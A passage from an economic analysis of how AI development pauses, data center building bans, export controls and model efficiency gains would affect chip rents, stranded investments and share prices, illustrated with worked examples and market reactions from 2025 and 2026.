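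The share of a lab's computing that goes to training and research also overstates the share of the world's chips that a rule on frontier development would affect, because hyperscalers use many of their chips for advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers. If frontier labs used half of the world's AI chips and put 70 percent of those into training and research, a complete ban on both would displace 35 percent of the world's AI chips. A rule that covered only the largest training runs might affect a fifth of that work, or 7 percent of the chips. With an elasticity of one, rents would then fall by 7 percent instead of 35. Whether a rule covers research therefore matters a great deal to chip owners. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better methods have historically reduced the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year.

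Training and inference also overlap. When a lab has AI agents write code and run experiments for its next model, the chips running those agents are doing inference. Training often includes inference too, because a model has to produce many trial answers before the lab can reward the good ones. An inspector who could tell only whether a chip was training or running a model would miss much of the research. To enforce a rule that covered research by AI agents, inspectors would have to check what the agents were working on, and the rule could displace more chips than the training clusters contain.

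### Locked chips and long pauses

The estimates so far are for displaced chips that can do other work. A stricter rule could lock them, so that nobody could use them until the pause ended. If 40 percent of chips were locked and the rest earned their old rent, the industry's rental income would fall 40 percent. If the same chips moved to inference instead, income would fall 29 percent at a demand elasticity of 1.5 and 47 percent at 0.8. Chip owners as a group would therefore earn more with some chips locked when demand is inelastic, as it is at 0.8. But the owners of the locked chips would bear the whole loss, and customers would not get cheaper computing.

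Those owners would lose more in a longer pause. If a two-year lock began when the example chip was one year old and hardware kept improving as usual, the chip would be worth about $9,000 at the start of the lock, compared with $44,000 without it. With a one-year lock, it would be worth about $21,000.

Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning both the chips and the supply chain that makes them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They chose a more permissive plan to keep the benefits of existing AI, but they warn that it works only if the halt comes early enough. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference.

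This makes a late pause more expensive for chip owners than an early one, because there would be more chips to strand by then, and inference, their next-best use, might also be prohibited. A year after the November 2025 draft, METR found that AI help had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace of improvement, which suggests that automated research is much closer than it was when the draft was written.

A pause of many years would cost chip owners little more than a pause of four or five years, because today's chips would reach the end of their lives by then anyway. The additional losses would fall mainly on the owners of buildings and substations, who expect them to serve several generations of chips. If labs no longer needed training clusters, many of the later generations would never be installed.

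### A forecast of the effect on share prices

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey published a model of a two-year pause in AI development on the blog Bayesian Investor, partly out of concern for a portfolio heavy in chip stocks. In the central case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent immediately. Semiconductor companies lose 56 percent of their value, hyperscalers 34 percent and frontier labs 69 percent. A year later, the index is still down 17.6 percent and semiconductor companies 49.5 percent, while companies outside AI have almost fully recovered.

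In McCluskey's scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development from the start of 2028, and capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, but cheaper computing increases demand for inference, which partly offsets the drop. After the pause, moderate regulation holds progress to half its unregulated rate. McCluskey also assumes that markets are mostly rational but briefly overreact, and that share prices before the pause are not a bubble.

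McCluskey then varied one assumption at a time. The ranges below show the immediate fall.

| Assumption | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% to 31.8% | 26.8% to 40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training | 22.2% to 31.2% | 26.3% to 38.9% |
| How fast the supply of computing could grow | 24.1% to 30.8% | 29% to 38.4% |
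| How strictly governments regulate AI after the pause | 24.5% to 30.3% | 29.5% to 37.7% |
| Whether the pause lasts one year or four | 27.5% to 29.6% | 33.7% to 36.7% |
| How many easy tasks remain for AI to take on | 27.1% to 28.4% | 33.2% to 34.9% |

The S&P 500 falls 18.9 percent if AI is less central to growth and less dependent on new training, and 35.9 percent with both assumptions at the high end.

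Quadrupling the length of the pause hardly changes the result, because almost none of the loss occurs during the pause. In the central case, the fast-growing part of the AI industry earns $930 billion in 2027 and $911 billion in 2028, the first year of the pause. In 2040 it earns $26 trillion, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. The yearly gaps add up to $543 trillion before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of that falls in 2028 and 2029. Share prices fall because investors give up on growth they had expected in the 2030s. Very little of this is a loss on existing chips, since the industry still uses most of them when its revenue drops 2 percent.

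The forecast therefore depends on McCluskey's assumption that by 2028 markets will expect the economy to be growing 30 percent a year by 2040, several times faster than any large economy has grown for long. Investors who never expected this growth would have much less to lose. All the sensitivity tests keep the assumption, so the true uncertainty is much wider than the table suggests. The program's outputs are also hard to reconcile. Its summary gives an implied loss of $840 trillion in the market value of AI companies, but the losses by sector, which produce the headline figure, add up to $20 trillion.

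### The market reaction of September 14, 2026

In September, investors had a chance to react to a possible slowdown. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman and other AI leaders quickly agreed. On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.36 percent, reducing its market value by $177 billion, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (第一财经, 2026). Shares of companies further up the supply chain fell more. ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, lost 7.25 percent, and two smaller European suppliers, Aixtron and Soitec, lost 11 and 13 percent. Chip factories buy most of this equipment to expand, so its makers depend on growth even more than Nvidia does.

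Shares of several of Nvidia's biggest customers rose instead. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet rose almost 2 percent that morning, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon fell about 1.6 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged.

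McCluskey's model doesn't predict this split. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks, was down almost 6 percent that morning. If a pause would cut chip companies' value by 56 percent, that fall could mean investors thought a pause had become about 11 percentage points more likely. But then the hyperscalers should have lost about 3.6 percent, and three of the four rose.

One explanation is that investors had a milder slowdown in mind than McCluskey did. Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for slower progress, and nobody had announced a halt to all large training runs. Luria doubted that the labs were slowing down at all. In a mild slowdown, a hyperscaler might save more on construction than it lost in future growth, but a strict two-year pause could still hurt it badly. Investors may also have already thought the hyperscalers were overspending and welcomed any reason for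 them to stop. The analyst Dan Ives argued that spending was not in danger because Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up.

Other news that day makes the fall in chip stocks hard to interpret. Oil was above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates alone could explain some of the fall in the shares of neoclouds, which depend on borrowed money. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft law that could also have worried investors, independently of Amodei's essay. Nvidia had already lost about 5 percent over the previous four trading days. But expensive oil and higher rates tend to push most shares down, so they don't easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The fact that chipmakers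 fell while their customers rose is better evidence about the slowdown than the size of either move.

Even on a day with no other news, a change in share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much damage they expect it to do. A 3 percent fall could mean that a total loss has become 3 percentage points more likely, or that a 10 percent loss has become 30 points more likely. One day's prices can't distinguish between the two. They are more useful for showing which companies investors expect to suffer most, and on September 14 those were the companies that sell equipment for new data centers.

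Rental prices are a better guide than share prices to how a pause affects existing chips. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that same month, but Nebius still raised its rental prices on October 1. Other customers were short of chips, so one lab's pause was evidently too small to create a surplus.

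## What building bans and export controls do to investments

A building moratorium stops new data centers but, unlike a pause, doesn't take work away from chips that are already running. It can strand land, permits, utility deposits for grid connections, half-finished buildings, and chips that arrive with nowhere to be installed. It can also make existing data centers more valuable, because competitors can't build new ones. Export controls don't affect domestic data centers, but they block chip sales to some buyers.

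### One owner, two sites

Suppose a company owns a 200-megawatt campus like the one Van Nieuwerburgh describes, with 84,000 chips that are one year old. It is also building a second campus and has spent $1.3 billion on the land, a grid connection and half of the building. It has placed a firm order for that campus's first 21,000 chips, at $67,000 each. Then a national ban stops all construction for two years.

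Assume that the ban leaves the supply of computing 20 percent smaller than it would have been. The formula for displaced chips then works in reverse, with *m* as the missing share of supply:

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = (1-m)^{-1/e}$$

Rents rise 16 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and 32 percent if it is 0.8. In the five-year example, a one-year-old chip was worth $44,000. Two years of higher rents add about $8,000 to that value in the first case and about $16,000 in the second.

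The ordered chips do much worse. If the owner stores them until the ban ends, they will rent for what a two-year-old design earns, and each is worth about $19,400 today instead of $75,000. The owner could instead sell them to someone replacing three-year-old chips. The buyer would give up an old chip worth $10,600 for each new one, so it could pay up to about $64,400 per new chip.

| Effect on the owner | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 0.8 |
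|---|---|---|
| Higher rents at the operating campus | +$680 million | +$1,370 million |
| Two-year delay to the second campus | −$230 million | −$230 million |
| Ordered chips stored until the ban ends | −$1,170 million | −$1,170 million |
| **Total if the chips go into storage** | −$720 million | −$30 million |
| **Total if they replace old chips elsewhere** | +$230 million | +$920 million |

So the owner could gain from a ban that allows upgrades and lose from one that forbids them. But even if upgrades are allowed, some older halls can't cool the newest racks, and an owner with a fixed-rent tenant couldn't raise the rent to reflect the shortage until the contract ended. The example also assumes that construction resumes. If it never did, the owner could lose most of the $1.3 billion rather than a fraction of it.

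A company that owned only the operating campus would gain either way, while a developer that owned only the planned one would lose. After New York restricted new data centers in July 2026, Mark Brennan, who manages a fund that owns shares in data center landlords, said that scarcity gives existing landlords pricing power and that some of those shares had risen since the announcement (Cheesley, 2026, *How Does New York Data Centre Ban Shift AI Odds?*). Brennan has a financial interest in that view, and a ban in one state probably has little effect on national rents, since developers can build in another.

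### What governments have enacted and proposed

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Sites covered | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Executive Order 62 | In force since July 14 | 50 megawatts or more | Until the state completes an environmental review, with a target of one year |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | Passed the legislature in June; not yet signed | 20 megawatts or more | One year |
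| Maine's LD 307 | Vetoed in April | 20 megawatts or more | Until November 1, 2027 |
| Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced in both houses | Any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", and most others above 20 megawatts that have AI-style racks or cooling | Until Congress passes new AI laws and expressly ends the ban |

New York's order was the first statewide moratorium, but it does not halt all data center construction. Under it, the state's environmental department must stop processing applications for discretionary permits to build or expand large data centers. According to the law firm Davis Polk's guide, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order exempts applications that the department had found complete before July 14, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Local governments can still issue their own permits.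 In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Kosek and Lee (2026) add that nothing in the text covers permit renewals for projects already under construction, though they advise owners to check.

Lawyers disagree about how long the order will last, which matters to developers who are paying interest on land. Kosek and Lee write that the environmental review is due within 12 months, but that the freeze ends whenever the review does. Another law firm, Phillips Lytle (2026), found a deadline for the review only in the governor's press release, not in the order.

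New York has very few data centers to strand (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to the state's grid. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, building them all would cost about $490 billion, but a place in the queue costs far less than a campus, and many of these projects might never have gone ahead. Most of the rest can move to another state, though their developers would lose whatever they have spent on sites and designs in New York.

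Davis Polk suggests that developers consider redesigning projects to fall below 50 megawatts, but that may not be enough. In Orangetown, DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a site that would still be under the limit, yet the planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. The legislature's stricter bill would also lower the threshold to 20 megawatts. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to the governor in early December.

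Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill that would have stopped state and local data center permits for about 18 months. Her veto letter called a moratorium "appropriate," and she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023 (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The town had worked on the project for two years, and the developers had a contract and several permits. The Maine House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). Mills did sign a law that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives, which makes new projects less profitable without stopping them.

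Local bans are more common. On November 3, 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 data center measures, and voters favored restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. A town ban may matter far more to a developer who has already bought land there than to one who is still choosing a site.

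Texas could have a much larger effect. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new data centers, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a moratorium that would last until the legislature can meet and pass restrictions. The moratorium could be short, but developers would have to wait without knowing what the restrictions would be.

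The federal bill goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March, and the House version, introduced on June 24, had nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Under the Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would have to stop too. The ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and protecting consumers, the environment and local communities. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

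The bill also forbids "upgrading" existing AI data centers but doesn't define the word. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one might be a repair, but replacing an old rack with a newer, more powerful one looks like an upgrade. If so, the ordered chips in the example would have to be stored or sent abroad. Chipmakers would lose their orders for new sites and many of the replacement orders that would otherwise sustain their business.

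In their op-ed *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue that pausing data centers amounts to pausing AI, because progress depends on computing. They are right that a long national ban would slow development. But labs could keep training better models on the chips they have, and could outbid other customers for more. Better methods would also let them do more with each chip. For owners of existing chips, pausing AI and banning data center construction have almost opposite effects, since the first can create a surplus of computing and the second a shortage.

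The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) calls the federal bill unlikely to pass, along with at least some of the moratoria that eleven other states were considering in April, three months before New York acted.

### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition and publishes the most widely quoted count of blocked and delayed projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about the same as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period, according to Fortune (2026).

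The free summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and Data Center Watch sells the project-level data. An earlier summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reports that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion over two years, so 72 percent of the total was only delayed. If the same split held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion and delayed about $93 billion. The split may have changed, because opponents now have more experience and more local bans to rely on.

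Even the totals for blocked projects overstate what owners lost, because they count each project's full value, most of which was probably still unspent when opposition stopped the project. The totals also don't show how much computing capacity was blocked, because some developers include chips in the values they announce and others don't. At Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, $130 billion would pay for about 3 gigawatts of complete data centers, or 10 gigawatts of buildings and power equipment without the chips.

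Many data centers also run late without any opposition. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26 percent of 110 projects due in 2025 slipped, which it attributes to shortages of labor and equipment, Latitude Media reports. Of the 16 gigawatts due worldwide in 2026, only 5 were under construction when Sightline counted. A project that faces protests and is also delayed by a transformer shortage could appear in both counts, and lifting a local ban wouldn't finish it any sooner.

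### Nvidia's H20 chip

Export controls have already stranded chips. In October 2023, the United States tightened its limits on the computing power of chips that companies could sell to China, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below them. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. It gave no grace period for chips that Nvidia had already made or ordered.

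Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In its filing for the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, it recorded $4.5 billion for excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations, less than it had expected because it could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The $4.5 billion charge is the best measure of stranding because it covers chips and parts that Nvidia had already bought or promised to buy. AMD took a charge of about $800 million for its own China chip, the MI308.

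The H20 was hard to resell because Nvidia had deliberately limited its computing power. It could do about 148 trillion operations a second in a common number format, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. Customers outside China could buy the full version or its successors, so few had reason to buy the H20, and Nvidia couldn't restore the missing computing power to a finished chip. It also couldn't easily make a weaker version for China, because the new rule covered chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Jensen Huang said at the time that Nvidia could not cut down that generation of chips any further.

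The H20 still had some value outside China because it had more and faster memory than the original H100, which is useful for inference. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier charge. In the terms of the loss formula, this next-best use was worth far less than the Chinese sales Nvidia had planned for. Chinese companies that already owned H20s could keep running them, and the shortage may have raised the value of those chips, as a building ban does for existing data centers.

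In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licenses after all. The first arrived in August, and US officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue. But China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Although Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

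The reversal therefore came too late to save most of the stranded value. A government can't make customers come back by withdrawing a rule, especially when their own government wants them to buy domestic chips. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the more powerful H200. President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, but in 2026 Chinese restrictions contributed to the $0.4 billion H200 charge described earlier.

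Nvidia absorbed the H20 charge easily, still earning $18.8 billion that quarter. The rule affected one product in one country, and the rest of the world was short of AI chips. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would restrict far more sales. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those it requires of Congress. Probably no country has such laws today. Because the bill would also ban building and upgrading AI data centers in the United States, new AI chips from the US would have almost no legal market. Nvidia would then have to renegotiate or write off much of its $390 billion in supply commitments. Chips that Nvidia's suppliers make in Taiwan and ship directly to other countries might escape a US export ban, depending on how regulators applied it.

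### The market fall of November 5, 2026

On November 3, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Two days later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), which attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would stall data center construction. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) and CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) give much the same explanation. Trump also blamed the election result, according to Rahman's *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (2026).

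| Group | Falls on November 5 |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9%; chip index 12% |
| Neoclouds | Nebius 15%, CoreWeave 10% |
| Data center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, more than 14% each |
| Power companies and their suppliers | GE Vernova 7.4%, Constellation Energy 2.5% |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft 3.6%, Alphabet and Amazon 2.2% each |

The timing fits this explanation poorly, because investors already knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the Dow Jones index had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. But Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, found signs of the fear during that rally. Vistra, a power producer, fell 14 percent on Wednesday, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13 percent. Nvidia fell only 3 percent, and some of the hyperscalers rose.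 A building ban should have roughly this effect, since it hurts companies that supply new sites and protects those that own existing ones.

Thursday's pattern fits less well. The hyperscalers' shares fell too, and those of companies that operate data centers fell much further. A building ban should raise the value of the sites they already run. The ban could still have hurt their shares, because investors had paid for growth at new sites that these companies need to borrow money to build. The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose to a record 12.7 percent of the amount insured.

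Several other things were going on. Interest rates had climbed since late summer, making it harder for neoclouds to raise money. Overnight, South Korea's main share index fell 5.3 percent and Taiwan's fell 3.2 percent. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11 percent after weak technology earnings. Oil prices rebounded. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Tesla and SpaceX also fell sharply, partly because investors thought Democrats might investigate Elon Musk's companies.

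Investors had also been losing confidence in AI spending for weeks. By Wednesday night, the Nasdaq had already fallen about 7 percent from its record of October 6, and after Thursday's fall it was nearly 12 percent below that record. A few days before the election, fears about spending had helped erase $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

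UBS analysts estimated that potential construction pauses put about 30 percent of the data center capacity due in the United States in 2028 at risk. In the earlier example of a fleet that grows 60 percent a year, losing 30 percent of the expansion would reduce that year's chip orders by about 22 percent. But one year's orders are only a small part of a chipmaker's value, many of the lost orders would come later, and other countries would still be buying. A delay of that size therefore can't explain the whole 12 percent fall in chip stocks. Either investors expected much longer limits, or their other worries caused much of the fall.

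The election was probably the trigger, given how sharply Vistra and Vertiv fell the day before. But investors were already worried about debt, interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off, and the day's prices can't show how much each worry contributed. On Friday, Trump defended the data center boom and the Nasdaq rose 1.1 percent, recovering about a fifth of Thursday's loss.

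## More efficient models and different hardware

New technology can change a chip's value even without new regulation. If engineers find a way to get the same answers with a sixth of the computing, every existing chip can do six times as much work. Chip owners gain if customers respond by buying far more AI, and lose if customers mostly keep the savings.

### The efficiency formula

Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and each one starts doing *g* times as much work. Customers will use all of that work only if its price falls to $g^{-1/e}$ of the old price, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Each chip then sells *g* times as much work at the lower price, so its rent changes by

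$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = g \times g^{-1/e} = g^{\,1-1/e}$$

| Elasticity | Threefold gain | Sixfold gain | Sixteenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −24% | −36% | −50% |
| 1.0 | No change | No change | No change |
| 1.1 | +11% | +18% | +29% |
| 1.5 | +44% | +82% | +152% |

In the five-year example, a one-year-old chip was worth $44,000. A sixfold efficiency gain would raise that to about $109,000 at an elasticity of 1.5 and reduce it to about $19,000 at 0.8. Both figures assume that rents would keep falling 29 percent a year after the gain as the chip aged.

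The formula assumes that the new method works as well on old chips as on new ones, and that competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that the number of chips stays fixed. In practice, higher rents would bring in new chips, which would push rents back down within a few years, while lower rents would discourage orders. The elasticity may also change, since customers might buy eagerly at first and then run out of uses.

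As before, *e* refers to demand for computing, not for AI services. If chips account for half the price of a service, demand for the service must have an elasticity of about two for demand for computing to have an elasticity of one.

Owners already expect models to become more efficient every year, so only an unexpectedly large or early gain can strand a chip.

### How strongly customers respond to lower prices

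In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth using in more places. AI companies often cite this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, to argue that efficiency will increase demand for chips. The argument holds only if the elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that AI use grows enough to more than offset the computing saved on each task.

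Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models. Several companies often sell access to the same model, so the researchers compared how each seller's volume changed when its price changed from day to day. The elasticity was just above one. But some of a seller's new customers had left another seller of the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. The researchers concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run.

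Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model version by comparing versions with different prices. That is probably too low. Expensive versions may have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Also, if the elasticity were 0.7, developers could earn more by raising their prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on OpenRouter, also found inelastic demand overall, though hobbyists and some developers flocked to cheap models.

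In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold during a discount from July 27 to August 14. If OpenRouter's customers got the same 80 percent cut, spending on Luna nearly tripled, and the price elasticity of demand was about 1.6. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other labs. This left less work for the chips running rival models, so the effect on total demand for computing was much smaller.

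Market growth can't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues find that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls about 71 percent a year. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. If falling prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about three. But much of the growth must have come from new users and better models, and some from business that moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

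Other papers make predictions about the elasticity of demand without measuring it. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that demand for inference will be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that it will become less elastic as more of the demand comes from business software, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, which can't easily do without AI when prices rise.

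Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that the world's data centers did 550 percent more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6 percent more electricity. Demand grew just enough to offset a roughly sixfold gain in efficiency. The researchers think AI will be different from this older computing because reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, can keep turning extra computing into better answers. But customers must still find those answers worth paying for, and Demirer and colleagues found that for many uses the best models didn't seem to justify their higher prices.

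The market's short-run elasticity is probably close to one, and may well be lower. It should rise over several years as companies build products around cheaper AI. At elasticities from 0.8 to 1.1, a sixfold surprise in efficiency would change rents by between −36 and +18 percent, so chip owners have more to lose than to gain at first.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched the best American ones. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, while leading American labs were spending hundreds of millions on a single training run. DeepSeek based that figure on about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each for V3's final training run, and left out earlier research, failed experiments and staff. It also charged about a tenth of what its rivals did.

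On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted instead that as AI became more efficient, "we will see exponentially more demand."

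Spending kept rising. The four largest American cloud companies had planned about $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the same firms, which Fitzgerald tracks, now expect to spend more than twice that in 2026. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before the DeepSeek fall and about $5.3 trillion just before its shares fell on September 14, 2026. The H100, already more than two years old when R1 came out, still rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026.

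DeepSeek's rivals did not start a price war after its release. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices for existing models barely moved in the following eight weeks. AI gets cheaper mainly because developers release new models that offer more for the money, while the prices of old models usually stay the same.

Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with SoftBank, is weak evidence that companies doubled down after DeepSeek, though the AI Now Institute gives it as an example. OpenAI announced the project on January 21, six days before Nvidia's shares fell, so it can't have been a response to the fall.

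The boom that followed doesn't prove that demand for computing is elastic. R1 helped popularize reasoning models, which use more computing for each answer, and later models could do much more than those of January 2025. An elasticity of 0.8 with rapidly growing demand could have produced the same boom as an elasticity of 1.5 with slower growth. The episode does show that one company's market value can fall by $589 billion without stranding the chips it has already sold.

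### Price cuts and falling rents in 2026

OpenAI's July price cuts could have caused a similar scare. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributes OpenAI's efficiency to better models, faster inference software and routing that keeps its hardware busy. But 정 reported that H100 rental prices rose 22 percent in the month to early September. The shortage of newer chips therefore seems to have outweighed any drop in demand caused by more efficient models.

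凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that contract prices for renting Nvidia's B300 and GB300, among the newest chips, fell 10 percent in November, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. For most contract types, it was the first monthly fall on record. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply, not more efficient models. About 600 megawatts were coming from Nvidia's partners, and SpaceX, which also runs large AI data centers, was building up to 3 gigawatts. New US export rules had also forced the owners of about 300 megawatts to look for new tenants.

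A method that saves memory could hurt some suppliers while helping others. A model stores a working record of each conversation in the chip's memory, which often limits how many people one chip can serve. If a new method halved the space each conversation needs, a chip with this limit could serve twice as many people. By the formula, the chip's rent would rise 26 percent at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall 16 percent at 0.8. Chip designers could also put less memory in each new chip, which would hurt memory makers even if chip orders did not fall. Nvidia would be exposed too, because it has promised to buy so much memory in advance.

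### How fast models are becoming more efficient

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. An early study by Ho and colleagues found a threefold improvement each year from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues combined many tests into a single scale to compare models with no tests in common. Their new estimate was about sixfold a year.

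MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for 2023 to 2025. It tracks models that reached a given level of ability with less computing than any before them. Many came from developers catching up with a leader, and copying a known result is easier than reaching it first.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by training small models themselves. They combined each year's published methods with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

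Small experiments probably understate the efficiency gains labs achieve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help more as training runs grow. In Davidson's made-up example, a design makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. Such methods are worth most to companies with huge fleets of chips, so they could increase demand for large clusters.

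Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to data that outsiders lack. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the 84,000 chips on Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus were H100s running at half speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. Yet Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The company evidently expects to use far more chips for running experiments and serving customers than for training the models it releases.

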